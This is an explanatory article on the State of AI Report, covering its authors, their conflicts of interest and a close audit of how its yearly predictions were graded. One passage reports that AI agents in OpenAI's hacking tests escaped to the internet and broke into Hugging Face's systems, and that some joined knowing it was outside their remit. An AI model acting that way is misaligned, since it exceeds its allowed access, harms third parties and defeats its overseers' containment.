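# The State of AI Report: its yearly predictions and how they have been scored

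## What the State of AI Report is and who has written it

The State of AI Report is a yearly survey of artificial intelligence, published as a slide deck that is free to read and to reuse with credit. Two technology investors, Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth, published the first edition on 29 June 2018 and wrote the report together until 2022. Benaich and his venture capital firm, Air Street Capital, have produced it since then. The ninth edition, *The State of AI Report 2026*, came out on 8 October 2026. Each edition covers what its authors found most important in the past year's research, business and politics, and ends with predictions for the next twelve months, eight in the first edition and nine in the latest. A year later, the authors publicly grade those predictions. They had graded 69 by October 2026.

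Benaich and Hogarth modeled the report's format on Internet Trends, an annual deck of charts about the internet business that Mary Meeker, an American investor and former bank analyst, had published for years. On the closing slide of their first deck, *State of AI* (2018), they thanked her "for the inspiration".

The report's length has varied. The first deck had a little over 150 slides, judging by the website's guide to it, Benaich and Hogarth's *State of AI Report 2018* (2018), which places the forecasts on page 152, just before the end. The 2021 deck had 188 slides, and the 2022 deck had 113 by the count in Slator's *State of AI Report Highlights*. The 2025 deck had 300, according to *The Year AI Went Industrial*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The 2026 deck had 244, according to PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), from a Korean developers' forum.

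The publication date has moved too. A reference page on the website, Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report*, gives late June for the first two editions and October for all the others. The forecasts of June 2019 therefore had about fifteen months, rather than twelve, to come true before the next edition appeared.

### The two authors

Benaich wrote in *State of AI Report 2026* (2026) that he became interested in AI during his PhD in computational and experimental cancer biology at Cambridge, and that he has invested in AI companies since 2013. Air Street Capital was a new firm when the first edition appeared. It now invests between $500,000 and $10 million at a time in companies built around AI, in fields from developer tools to biotech and defence.

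Hogarth studied engineering at Cambridge, specialising in machine learning, and for his master's project built a computer vision system to classify images of breast cancer biopsies. He later co-founded and ran Songkick, a concert service that 17 million people used each month. In 2018 he was an angel investor, with his own money in more than 30 start-ups, and by the 2021 edition in more than 100. By the 2022 edition he had also co-founded Plural, a venture capital firm.

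Outside researchers review the slides each year. Othmane Sebbouh, a PhD student in machine learning in Paris, was research assistant on the 2021 edition.

### What the editions cover

The 2018 deck had sections on research, talent, industry, politics and predictions. The talent section was gone by 2022, and the 2022 report added one on safety. In 2025 Benaich added a survey of more than 1,200 AI practitioners, 95% of whom used AI at work or at home. That figure covers people willing to fill in a survey for AI practitioners, not the general public.

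The research section of the 2018 report describes the field before large language models. Much of the section explains transfer learning, in which developers train a model on one task and reuse what it has learned on another, so that the second task needs less data. In the report's example, researchers retrained a Google image-recognition network on 129,450 clinical images of 2,032 skin diseases, and it then did better than most of 21 Stanford dermatologists at judging which lesions were dangerous. Benaich later presented this work as a precursor of today's language models in Air Street Press, his firm's publication, and admitted that nobody on the team had foreseen how severely those models would disrupt established companies. By 2026 the subject had become AI that helps to build AI. Benaich reported an internal index from the AI company Anthropic, on which its system Claude led 26% of the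 measured research and development on models in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still set the tasks and supervised the work.

According to the first report, the chip maker NVIDIA's data-centre business had passed $2 billion a year, was more than doubling annually and made up almost a fifth of the group's revenue. In the 2026 edition, Benaich put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion by late summer, up from about $30 billion at the start of the year. Four large American cloud companies expected to spend about $733 billion on capital investments in 2026. These figures measure different things and can't be compared directly, but they give an idea of how much the AI industry grew in eight years.

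Politics began with jobs and national strategies. Benaich and Hogarth went through American surveys on automation and trials of a basic income in Finland, Ontario and elsewhere. Then they listed what governments had promised for AI:

- China planned a $2.1 billion AI park in Beijing and wanted to lead the world by 2030.
- France committed €1.5 billion over five years.
- The UK allocated £603 million of new public money, with £300 million from private companies to match part of it.

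In 2018 governments were mostly offering money, but the 2026 edition is about governments exerting control. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by suspending both models for everybody, and announced on 1 July that access was back. Benaich concluded that the US government could immediately cut off other countries from a technology they depended on. He also covered Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted access for any lawful use, while Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

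The report took up AI safety late. Its best-known early finding on the subject is a 2021 head count, which appears in two versions. In the summary at the front of *State of AI Report*, Hogarth and Benaich (2021) gave fewer than 50 researchers working full-time on AI safety at the major labs. On a slide 150 pages later, they counted fewer than 100 across seven leading organisations working on alignment, the problem of making sure that powerful AI systems have goals that match people's own. The second count includes academic groups as well as companies, which may explain the difference, though they did not reconcile the two. They had gathered the numbers themselves. Benaich recalled on Air Street Press that several technology companies complained afterwards, but none would supply an accurate higher figure.

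The figure in the 2022 edition was about 300 researchers at large labs. That is a steep rise for one year, and I would guess some of it comes from a change in who was counted.

The same edition was the first with a separate section on safety, according to the website's page for Benaich and Hogarth's *State of AI Report 2022* (2022). In the deck itself, Benaich, Hogarth and colleagues (2022) limited the section to catastrophic risks from highly capable future systems and ways to identify and reduce them. That definition excludes bias and unfair automated decisions, which had dominated the ethics debates of the report's early years.

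By 2026 the section covered actual incidents. During OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability, with safeguards reduced, AI agents reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They ran code on 41 of its machines, accessed credentials and internal data, and downloaded four private repositories. Benaich cited an investigation by two safety research groups, METR and Redwood, which found that about 700 agents had joined the attack after OpenAI accidentally gave them impossible tasks. Some agents recognised that cheating in this way was unethical and outside their remit, but took part anyway. Hugging Face tried to investigate with commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked its requests because they contained attack code, so it used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run.

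### Hogarth's move to government

In 2018, alongside the first edition, Hogarth published the essay "AI Nationalism", in which he argued that progress in machine learning would lead governments to treat AI as a national asset and compete over it. In April 2023 he wrote a second essay, for the Financial Times, on slowing the race to what he called "God-like AI". He objected that a few companies were competing to build systems more capable than people, with too little democratic oversight.

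Two months later the UK government appointed him chair of its new Foundation Model Taskforce, a unit for studying the most advanced AI models and their risks. The Taskforce later became the AI Safety Institute and, in February 2025, the AI Security Institute.

His investments were a problem because he part-owned some of the companies the Taskforce would deal with. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, a public register from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, lists the terms he agreed to. He sold his shares in Anthropic and in two smaller AI companies, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI company, although officials had judged it outside the Taskforce's scope. The sale price was the value in June 2023, when he became chair, so that he would not gain from later events. He kept his shares in Stability AI, which makes image generators,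 but arranged to receive no personal profit from them. He stayed at Plural but agreed to keep out of its decisions on companies directly within the institute's scope, and out of government purchases from companies in which he had an interest.

He did not work on the 2023 edition, which was published that October. *State of AI Report 2023* (Benaich, 2023) lists Benaich as its only author. His team included Sebbouh, by then a venture fellow at Air Street Capital.

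It is unclear whether Hogarth still chairs the institute in late 2026. The register, last updated in February 2025, lists his term as ending on 9 December 2025. In September 2026 the government named Jade Leung as the new vice-chair, but the Cabinet Office's announcement, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), does not name the chair.

Another contributor, Nitarshan Rajkumar, also went into government. He was a PhD student at Cambridge when he worked on the 2022 edition as one of the four people who produced it. Benaich and Hogarth thanked him in their launch note, State of AI Report (2022), for his help on AI safety in particular. He became Senior Policy Adviser to the UK's technology secretary. In that post he co-founded the institute that Hogarth chaired and co-created the AI Safety Summit, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan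 Rajkumar*. He left the civil service in August 2024 after two years, as the British technology news site UKTN (2024) reported. He must therefore have joined around the time the 2022 edition came out, well before Hogarth's appointment.

Two of the four producers of that edition helped build the British government's main body for testing advanced AI. This matters to anyone reading the older decks for their forecasts on regulation, because the authors were not always outside observers.

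### The authors' financial interests

The people who write the State of AI Report invest in the companies and sectors it covers. In the last slides of the 2018 deck, they declared conflicts of interest involving ten start-ups, including the drug-discovery company LabGenius, and eight public companies, including Alphabet, NVIDIA, Microsoft and Alibaba. Much of the deck was about those eight public companies.

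The 2021 edition has the clearest case of an author making a forecast about a company he had invested in. Hogarth and Benaich predicted that Anthropic, then a new company, would publish research on the level of the most famous AI systems and establish itself as a "third pole" of research into artificial general intelligence. Three slides later, Hogarth disclosed that he was an investor in Anthropic. The report also had two favourable slides on Anthropic's governance and put the company first, at 42%, in a chart of the share of staff working on alignment. Hogarth stood to gain if readers believed all this, though it may have been fair, and Anthropic did become one of the leading AI companies.

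Benaich has continued to disclose conflicts of interest since he took over, though not always in the same detail. *The Year AI Went Industrial* describes the conflicts he acknowledged in 2025 as unspecified. In the robotics passage of his 2026 launch essay, by contrast, he named Sereact, Wayve, Black Forest Labs and Odyssey as investments just before reporting promising results from Wayve and Odyssey. He also named the protein-design company Profluent as an investment.

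The website calls the report independent. Its *About the State of AI* page contrasts the report with vendor-sponsored surveys and claims that no AI vendor or lab pays for it. That has some value, but the author could still own shares in the companies he writes about. The 2018 and 2021 decks both put the declaration of interests after the closing thanks, where few readers will see it. The same place is worth checking first in other editions, particularly before relying on a forecast about a single company.

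### Hit, partial and miss

The authors also grade their own forecasts as hit, partial or miss on the website, and as "Yes", "Sort of" or "No" in the slide decks. A hit means that, in the authors' judgement, the forecast event happened. A partial means that some of it did, or that something close to it did. A miss means that it did not happen in time.

The 2021 deck, in which Hogarth and Benaich graded their 2020 forecasts, includes a hit, a "Sort of" and a miss. They predicted that attention-based neural networks, the design behind today's language models, would achieve the best results in computer vision. This was a hit, as such a model reached first place on ImageNet, the standard image-recognition test. They gave themselves a "Sort of" for predicting that a large company would close its AI lab after a change of strategy, because Alibaba's lab had fizzled out in an internal restructuring.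 They also predicted that Chinese and European defence start-ups working on AI would together raise over $100 million within twelve months. This was a miss, as funding had not reached that level "yet".

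## How a prediction is written and graded, and how to check a verdict

Each edition has contained between six forecasts (in 2019) and ten (in 2023, 2024 and 2025). The authors attach no probabilities, so readers can't tell how likely the authors thought each forecast was. The next edition lists the verdicts in a table, usually with one line of evidence for each.

According to the State of AI Report website, each forecast should be checkable within about a year, with "a named event, a threshold, a deadline". The authors promise that the original wording "is never edited after publication, and verdicts are never quietly revised". They grade a forecast as partial only when it was right in direction but failed a specific condition, for example because the event was the wrong size or a number approached the threshold without crossing it. They admit that grading involves judgement and advise readers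 to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion".

Some forecasts are too vague for these rules. In 2018 Benaich and Hogarth predicted that deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, would continue to dominate the discussion without major alternatives appearing. They gave themselves a partial and wrote that it was "not entirely clear how to evaluate this". One of the nine forecasts now open reads, in full, "AGI 2027." AGI is artificial general intelligence, which Hogarth and Benaich defined in 2022 as machines that could match and then exceed people across all economically valuable tasks. The forecast has a deadline, but whoever grades it will have to decide what would count as achieving AGI.

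### Checking a verdict

To check a verdict, a reader needs the original sentence from the deck where it first appeared, because later decks often shorten the forecasts and sometimes change them. The scorecard on the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* page links to the source slides. The reader can then list the sentence's conditions, including who has to do what, how much of it, and by when, and compare the evidence with each one. The date of the evidence matters too, because something that happened before the forecast can't make it come true.

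The forecast about NVIDIA and Arm is a good one to practise on. NVIDIA was trying to buy Arm, a British chip designer, when Hogarth and Benaich predicted in October 2020 that it "does not end up completing its acquisition". The deal already had public opponents. Hogarth and Benaich's deck had a slide on one of them, Hermann Hauser, who had helped to found Arm and argued that the sale would cost British jobs and end Arm's neutrality among the chip makers it supplied. Still, the buyer and the seller both wanted the deal, so the forecast had a real chance of being wrong.

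The forecast has only one condition, that NVIDIA never completes its purchase of Arm. In October 2021 Hogarth and Benaich graded it "Yes" because the deal had missed its deadline and was under active investigation. That grade was early, since the deal was still pending and could have gone through. But NVIDIA and SoftBank, which owned Arm, called it off in February 2022, citing regulatory challenges, according to the State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right*. The forecast came true, so the "Yes" is correct.

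### Generous hits

Other hits fail the same check. The first forecast of 2020 was that the race to build larger language models would continue "and we see the first 10 trillion parameter model". Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and their count is a rough measure of the model's size. OpenAI's GPT-3, released that year, had 175 billion, so the forecast was for a model about 57 times as large.

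Hogarth and Benaich called this a hit because Microsoft had shown it could train models with up to 32 trillion parameters. They added that it was unclear whether such models would learn better representations than existing ones, a caveat missing from the website's scorecard. I'd call this a partial, because showing that you can train a model of that size is different from producing one that people can use.

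Their 2021 table also words the forecast differently, as "The first 10 trillion parameter dense model." A dense model uses all its parameters on every input, while a sparse model uses only some of them and so needs less computation at the same size. Adding "dense" therefore made the forecast harder to fulfil and gave the authors no advantage. But anyone who reads only the 2021 deck will judge the forecast by wording the authors did not publish in 2020.

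A 2021 forecast about image recognition is easier to check because both of its main conditions are numbers. The best model on ImageNet at the time, CoAtNet-7, had 2.44 billion parameters and put the right label first on 90.88% of images. Hogarth and Benaich predicted that small hybrid models would match that accuracy with ten times fewer parameters, which means at most 244 million. Their evidence a year later was Google's MaxViT:

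| | Forecast | MaxViT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 90.88% | 89.53% |
| Parameters | 244 million or fewer | 475 million |
| Reduction from CoAtNet-7 | 10 times | 5.1 times |

Hogarth and Benaich wrote that MaxViT "almost matched" the older model and graded the forecast "Yes". MaxViT missed both numbers and also scored below the 90.45% that the 2021 deck gives for the model CoAtNet-7 had overtaken. The website's definition allows at most a partial when a model approaches a threshold without crossing it.

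The forecast about AI music is worse. In October 2023 Benaich predicted that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart, or the Spotify Top Hits 2024. When Benaich graded this a hit a year later, he gave two pieces of evidence:

- "Heart on My Sleeve", a track with AI imitations of the singers Drake and The Weeknd, which he said had "already" achieved this the year before
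- another AI-generated song, which reached number 27 in Germany

If the first song had already done what was predicted, it can't count as an event of the following year. The second was in the wrong country and 17 places too low. Neither song meets the conditions, so the prediction should be graded a miss.

### When the wording changes

The most serious change of wording concerns chips for inference, which means running a trained model to answer users' requests. The original 2023 forecast, that a large AI company "acquires an inference-focused AI chip company", survives in a question on a play-money prediction market, *Will a large AI company (e.g. OpenAI) acquire an inference-focused AI chip*. In the 2024 deck the verb became "acquires or builds", and the verdict was "Yes".

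Benaich named no acquisition. He reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was said to be raising huge sums for chips, and that Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft continued to build and improve their own. "Continued" implies that this work was already under way. The 2020 deck had described Google's advances in AI hardware, so at least part of the new forecast was true years before it was made. Judged by its original wording, the prediction was a miss.

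The change also affected people who had bet on the market question, because the 2024 report's verdict was to settle it. Traders at one point put the chance of an acquisition at 31%, and anyone who had correctly bet against one stood to lose.

The website's scorecard now shows the broader sentence instead of the original, although the authors are never supposed to edit the wording. According to a note beside the verdict, the 2024 deck "broadened" it. Including this note is better than hiding the change, but the scorecard should also show the original sentence.

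### Evidence without a date, and looser matches

In 2024 Benaich predicted that an app or website "created solely by someone with no coding ability" would go viral. He judged the prediction correct, citing Formula Bot, a tool for writing spreadsheet formulas. Its maker built it on Bubble, a service for making apps without code. Formula Bot had drawn 100,000 visitors overnight and earned $30,000 in three months.

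The State of AI Report scorecard doesn't give a date for that night, and the verdict depends on it. Formula Bot probably went viral in 2022, two years before the forecast, and if so, it isn't evidence that the forecast came true. The forecast may still have come true, because AI tools that write code for beginners spread quickly in 2025, but the scorecard would need a different example to support it.

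Smaller gaps turn up elsewhere in the scorecard:

- The 2022 edition had a forecast that generative audio tools would attract over 100,000 developers. The evidence was that two companies each claimed over a million users, which isn't the same group of people.
- The same edition had a forecast of a language model trained on ten times as much data as Chinchilla, an earlier DeepMind model. The evidence was a reported 13 trillion tokens (pieces of text) for GPT-4, against 1.4 trillion, or 9.3 times as much.
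- A 2021 forecast was that agents trained by trial and error would beat people in "large and rich" games, using a particular kind of model. The evidence was two systems that had made "progress in this direction", and one of them was not trained by trial and error.

I wouldn't argue over the GPT-4 verdict, since the figure was only a report and 9.3 is close to ten. I would question the verdict on the games forecast, because a partial grade is meant for progress towards a result.

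### Harsh verdicts

The authors have also been too hard on themselves. In 2023 Benaich predicted that financial institutions would launch "GPU debt funds" to replace venture capital in paying for computing power. The funds would lend money for GPUs, the chips that most AI developers use, so that start-ups would not have to sell shares to buy them. Benaich graded this a miss in October 2024, and wrote that "we're yet to see anyone go down the debt route".

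That was wrong. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out NVIDIA's chips, had borrowed $2.3 billion against its GPUs in August 2023 and raised another $7.5 billion of debt in May 2024. Large investment firms, including Blackstone and Magnetar, led the lending both times.

A partial seems right to me, because institutions did lend on a large scale against GPUs, but in a different form from the one Benaich had described. The first loan came two months before the forecast, so it can't count. The second fell within the year, but it went to one company, while the forecast was about funds set up for this kind of lending. It is also hard to show that the debt replaced venture capital that CoreWeave would otherwise have raised.

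In 2022, Hogarth, Benaich and their team predicted that NVIDIA would announce a strategic relationship with "an AGI focused organisation". The next year's report graded this a partial because NVIDIA had invested in many such organisations, including Cohere, Inflection and Adept, "rather than one". That is an odd reason, since if those investments count as strategic relationships, several of them still satisfy a forecast of one.

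Correcting errors in both directions would change the totals, though the generous hits above outnumber the harsh verdicts.

### Partials for events that are still open

Some partials mean only that the authors graded too soon. In 2023 Benaich predicted that a generative AI media company would be investigated for misuse during the 2024 US election. The next edition came out on 10 October 2024, almost four weeks before the vote. Benaich gave the prediction a partial, commenting, "Not yet, but there's still time." This doesn't fit the website's definition of a partial, because there had been no event of the wrong size or involving the wrong company. The forecast was still open when it was graded, and the scorecard continues to list it as a partial.

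The same thing happened two years later, when Benaich predicted in the 2025 edition that "datacenter NIMBYism" would take the US by storm and sway certain midterm or gubernatorial elections in 2026. NIMBY stands for "not in my back yard", and the term refers to local opposition to the large buildings full of computers that run AI. The report is published every October, before the November elections, so it is a poor place to grade forecasts about them.

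When Benaich graded the prediction, there was good evidence for its first half. He cited a March Gallup survey in which 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, compared with 53% for a nuclear plant. Local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 45 projects in the second quarter, worth nearly $68 billion in planned investment. Critics of data centres had also won primaries. The effect on the November results was unknown, so he graded the prediction as partial.

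The State of AI Report's *AI Infrastructure Is Becoming Local Politics* set out the test for a hit before the prediction was graded. The evidence had to show that an AI infrastructure project had "materially shaped" a 2026 race. It could be a campaign advertisement, debate, poll, candidate's platform or post-election analysis.

The elections on 3 November produced a lot of evidence of this kind. According to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), an Associated Press story, campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres. Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centres won governorships from Republicans in Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa. In Wisconsin the winning Democrat, David Crowley, had first opposed a moratorium on data centres, then supported one under pressure from his Republican opponent. Clayton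 Tucker, the first Democrat elected Texas agriculture commissioner since 1986, said his promise to fight data centres had been critical to his victory.

Voters also decided 47 local measures on data centres, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them (Lundry, 2026, *Data Center Doldrums*). These results strongly support the "takes the US by storm" part of the forecast. They don't help grade the second half, because local measures are not midterm or gubernatorial races.

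It is harder to say whether the issue changed who won. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) credits it with helping the Democrats. Lundry thinks voters cared mainly about the cost of living, and that data centres were the visible part of it. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reported that a majority of voters told exit pollsters data centres were a top issue, but ABC News reported that they were not among the top issues for most voters. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that large majorities of voters opposed building them in their own communities, but those voters could still have chosen a governor for other reasons.

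I think the forecast is now a hit on the test published on the website. If "sways" means that a different candidate would otherwise have won, the forecast is still unproven, and a winner's explanation of his own victory is weak evidence. The rules forbid quiet revisions but not open ones, so Benaich could regrade the forecast in the 2027 edition and explain why.

### The 2022 slide of revisited forecasts

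Hogarth and Benaich have revisited old verdicts before. In the 2022 deck, they added a slide headed "Predictions, revisited - better late than never!" with new verdicts on six forecasts from earlier editions. They raised five of the six, and the other was already a hit.

| Forecast | First verdict | 2022 verdict | Evidence in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies becomes an explicit part of the US–China trade war (2018) | Miss | Hit | The US CHIPS Act stops companies that take its subsidies from expanding in China |
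| The government of an OECD country blocks a US or Chinese purchase of a leading machine learning company (2018) | Miss | Hit | The UK and others "blocked" NVIDIA's purchase of Arm |
| A major AI company substantially changes how it is governed (2019) | Miss | Hit | Anthropic set itself up as a public benefit corporation |
| Facebook makes a major breakthrough in augmented and virtual reality with 3D computer vision (2020) | Miss | Partial | A new 3D software tool, not yet applied to either |
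| Chinese and European defence start-ups together raise over $100 million in twelve months (2020) | Miss | Hit | Helsing, a German company, raised $100 million in 2022 |
| NVIDIA does not complete its purchase of Arm (2020) | Hit | Hit | The companies formally cancelled the deal in 2022 |

The forecast about chips is the best argument for such a slide. Benaich and Hogarth predicted in 2018 that the US and China would fight over access to advanced chips, and by 2022 this was a central part of the conflict. The forecast was about three years early, so it failed for 2019, but it was right about the direction and would have been useful as a guide to the coming decade.

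The defence upgrade is weaker. The authors predicted a wave of start-ups, but the upgrade relies on one German company, whose funding in 2022 came too late. The funding also doesn't exceed $100 million, at least by the figure on the slide.

The failed Arm deal appears as evidence for two forecasts. It fits the 2020 forecast exactly but the 2018 one badly, because the 2018 forecast required a government to block the purchase of a leading machine learning company. NVIDIA and SoftBank ended the deal themselves under pressure from regulators, and Arm, which designs chips, fits that description only loosely.

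The State of AI Report website keeps the first verdicts in its totals despite these upgrades. The 2018 edition still has three hits, one partial and four misses, one of which is the chip forecast. The report defends this in its comments on early forecasts: "A one-year clock punishes calls that are early, and it should".

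## How to add up the record and what to compare it with

The totals on the State of AI Report website use the first verdict on each forecast:

| Edition | Graded | Hits | Partials | Misses | Strict hit rate | Half-credit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 38% | 44% |
| 2019 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% |
| 2020 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 63% | 69% |
| 2021 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
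| 2022 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 56% | 61% |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2024 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2025 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% |
| Total | 69 | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% |

The strict hit rate is hits divided by all graded forecasts, or 33 ÷ 69 = 48%. The half-credit rate, which the website calls "accuracy", counts each partial as half a hit, which gives (33 + 6.5) ÷ 69 = 57%. Published scores may use either rate, so it helps to check which one is being quoted. In his October 2025 launch letter on Air Street Press, Benaich gave the 2024 edition's score as 5/10, while the website lists its accuracy as 60%.

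With only 69 forecasts, the usual 95% margin of error on the strict rate is about 12 percentage points either way. That margin assumes the forecasts succeed or fail independently, but some don't. The 2021 and 2022 editions both predicted that AI chip start-ups would be bought or fail, and both were wrong because the start-ups stayed in business without being bought.

### Before and after Hogarth left

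The five editions Hogarth co-wrote had 39 forecasts, with 21 hits, 4 partials and 14 misses. That is 54% on the strict rate and 59% with half credit for partials. Benaich's three editions since then had 30 forecasts, with 12 hits, 9 partials and 9 misses, which gives 40% and 55%.

If the chance of a hit had stayed the same, luck alone would produce a gap at least as big as this 14-point drop about one time in three. Most of the drop comes from the 2025 edition, which had two hits out of ten. The 2023 and 2024 editions together had ten out of 20, close to the earlier rate. The five partials in the 2025 edition include the data-centre forecast, which Benaich graded before the elections it was about. The subjects of the forecasts also changed over the years, and perhaps their difficulty did too. Nobody can tell from these numbers whether Hogarth's leaving mattered.

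### How much the grading matters

For seven of the hits, the evidence doesn't meet the forecast's wording, or may not meet it. These are the forecasts about the ten-trillion-parameter model, the small image-recognition model, the AI song, the inference-chip acquisition, the app made by a non-coder, the audio tools and the game-playing agents. The table shows the totals with those seven regraded, and with the upgrades from the 2022 deck.

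| Grading | Hits | Partials | Misses | Strict | Half-credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First verdicts | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% |
| With the 2022 upgrades | 37 | 14 | 18 | 54% | 64% |
| Seven generous hits become partials | 26 | 20 | 23 | 38% | 52% |
| Seven generous hits become misses | 26 | 13 | 30 | 38% | 47% |
| Disputed verdicts corrected in both directions | 30 | 15 | 24 | 43% | 54% |

The last row is the fairest. In it, the song and the chip acquisition drop to misses, and the two model-size forecasts and the games forecast drop to partials. The app and the audio tools stay as hits because better evidence might support them. NVIDIA's strategic relationship and the data-centre backlash rise to hits, and the GPU debt funds rise to a partial. The resulting half-credit rate is only three points below the published one.

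The 2022 upgrades are a poor basis for a total because Hogarth and Benaich gave extra time to selected forecasts from three editions, and nobody has done the same for later editions. Many forecasts that something will happen also come true if they are given enough extra time.

Some readers have found the grading strict. In *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the 5/10 for the 2024 edition "tough but fair". He also quoted Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thought the score could have been seven or eight. But both were judging only the 2024 edition, and most of the doubtful hits are in earlier ones.

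### Results by topic

In July 2026 the State of AI Report broke down by topic the 59 forecasts graded by then. Its table leaves out two topics that had only one forecast each, university degrees (a hit) and a programming tool (a miss). The right-hand column adds the ten forecasts from the 2025 edition, using the topic labels on the website's scorecard.

| Topic | Forecasts, July 2026 | Half-credit rate | Forecasts, with 2025 edition | Half-credit rate |
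|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 10 | 75% | 11 | 68% |
| Policy | 6 | 67% | 7 | 64% |
| Biology | 3 | 67% | 3 | 67% |
| Safety | 3 | 67% | 4 | 63% |
| Media | 3 | 67% | 5 | 50% |
| Research | 16 | 63% | 18 | 64% |
| Hardware | 8 | 44% | 8 | 44% |
| Geopolitics | 4 | 38% | 7 | 43% |
| Investment | 4 | 38% | 4 | 38% |

The State of AI Report concluded that it was better at predicting technology and the companies that build it than at predicting dealmakers and governments. This is plausible for dealmakers but fits badly with the 67% for policy, although one of the three policy hits was a forecast of "limited progress" on global governance.

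Most of these groups are too small to rank. There are only four investment forecasts, so changing one miss to a hit raises the rate by 25 points. The rates also depend on how forecasts are categorized. A forecast about investment in humanoid robots is counted under industry, and moving it to investment would change the July figures to 83% for industry and 30% for investment.

### How the authors explain their misses

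The authors mostly blame timing for the missed forecasts. Their main example is the 2018 forecast about chips and the trade war. Another is Benaich's 2023 forecast that somebody would spend over $1 billion training a single model, which he graded a miss in 2024 and the authors now describe as "overtaken by events". Air Street Press' *The State of AI Report 5 years* gives the same explanation for the chip start-ups, whose consolidation "has not happened … yet".

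The explanation that a prediction was merely early is hard to disprove, because an event with no deadline can always still happen. It fits the trade war forecast, which described what governments later did. It is less convincing for ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines. Hogarth and Benaich predicted in 2021 that its market value would reach $500 billion, but a year later it was about $165 billion. Anyone who had bought shares because of that forecast would have been poorly served, even if it was only early.

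The State of AI Report also admits underrating investors' enthusiasm. In 2024 Benaich predicted that investment in humanoid robots would "trail off" because companies would struggle to find a product that customers wanted. Instead, investment rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. One company, Figure, raised more than $1 billion at a valuation of $39 billion, 15 times its valuation 19 months earlier. The total would have grown even without Figure.

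State of AI Report's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* explains that the forecast combined two questions: whether the robots would work as a business, and whether investors would keep funding the attempt. Investors didn't wait for customers because they were betting that the models behind chatbots would also make general-purpose robots possible. Benaich may still turn out to be right on the first question.

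Their third explanation is that they sometimes picked the right trend but the wrong company. Benaich predicted in 2024 that strong results from Apple's research would speed up personal AI that runs on users' devices. On-device AI did gain ground, but mainly through small models that anyone can download, some of which run on a computer with 16 GB of memory. Apple delayed the new version of its assistant Siri until 2026. In January of that year, it turned to Google for the model behind Siri, a custom version of Gemini that costs Apple about $1 billion a year. State of AI Report's *Why We Were Wrong About Apple* attributes the mistake to treating good research papers as a sign that good products would follow.

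The website's definition of a partial includes "the right trend through the wrong actor", and the authors describe the Apple forecast in almost exactly that way. By their own rule, they should have scored it as a partial instead of a miss. Rescoring it would add less than a point to the half-credit rate.

### Why a hit rate doesn't measure skill

A 48% hit rate could be excellent or poor, depending on how likely the predicted events were. The State of AI Report argues that most of its forecasts have a low base rate, meaning that events of that kind seldom happen in a given year. It adds that predicting nothing unusual would score well but be uninformative.

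Four of their forecasts predicted that nothing unusual would happen. In 2019 Benaich and Hogarth forecast that no self-driving company would drive more than 15 million miles that year, and the leader, Waymo, drove 1.45 million. In other editions they forecast that deep learning would continue to dominate, that global AI governance would make little progress, and that NVIDIA's challengers would fail to weaken its position. Three of the four were hits and one was a partial hit. Without them the record is 46% under strict scoring and 55% with half credit for partial hits, so they didn't inflate it much.

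Difficulty is harder to judge for the rest. The State of AI Report considers its most difficult hit to be the 2024 forecast that an open-source model would beat OpenAI's o1 at reasoning, which the Chinese company DeepSeek achieved within three months. Mowshowitz called it easy, but only after it had come true. Prediction-market prices from October 2024 would be better evidence than either opinion, and Manifold's *10 x State of AI Report 2024 Predictions about 2025* covered all ten forecasts from that edition.

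It would help most if the authors gave a probability for each prediction, because that would allow two standard tests. The first is calibration. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The second is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

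In October 2025 Mowshowitz asked OpenAI's model GPT-5-Pro for probabilities on the new edition's forecasts. These are its scores on the two that became hits:

- A Chinese lab overtakes the American labs on a major leaderboard: 74%, so (1 − 0.74)² = 0.07.
- A major lab returns to open-sourcing frontier models to win over the US administration: 22%, so (1 − 0.22)² = 0.61.

GPT-5-Pro's Brier score across all ten forecasts is 0.16 if partials count as events that didn't happen. Benaich's would be 0.80 if he had been certain of all ten. He surely wasn't, but he published no probabilities from which to calculate a fairer score.

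### What outsiders expected

One way to judge the State of AI Report's record is to compare it with outside forecasts. If well-informed people expect four of an edition's predictions to come true and seven do, the authors probably knew something those people didn't.

The 2020 edition's score can be compared directly with forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. There, 31 forecasters answered the question *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020). Their median forecast was 4.01 out of eight, with quartiles of about 3 and 5. The State of AI Report judged five true.

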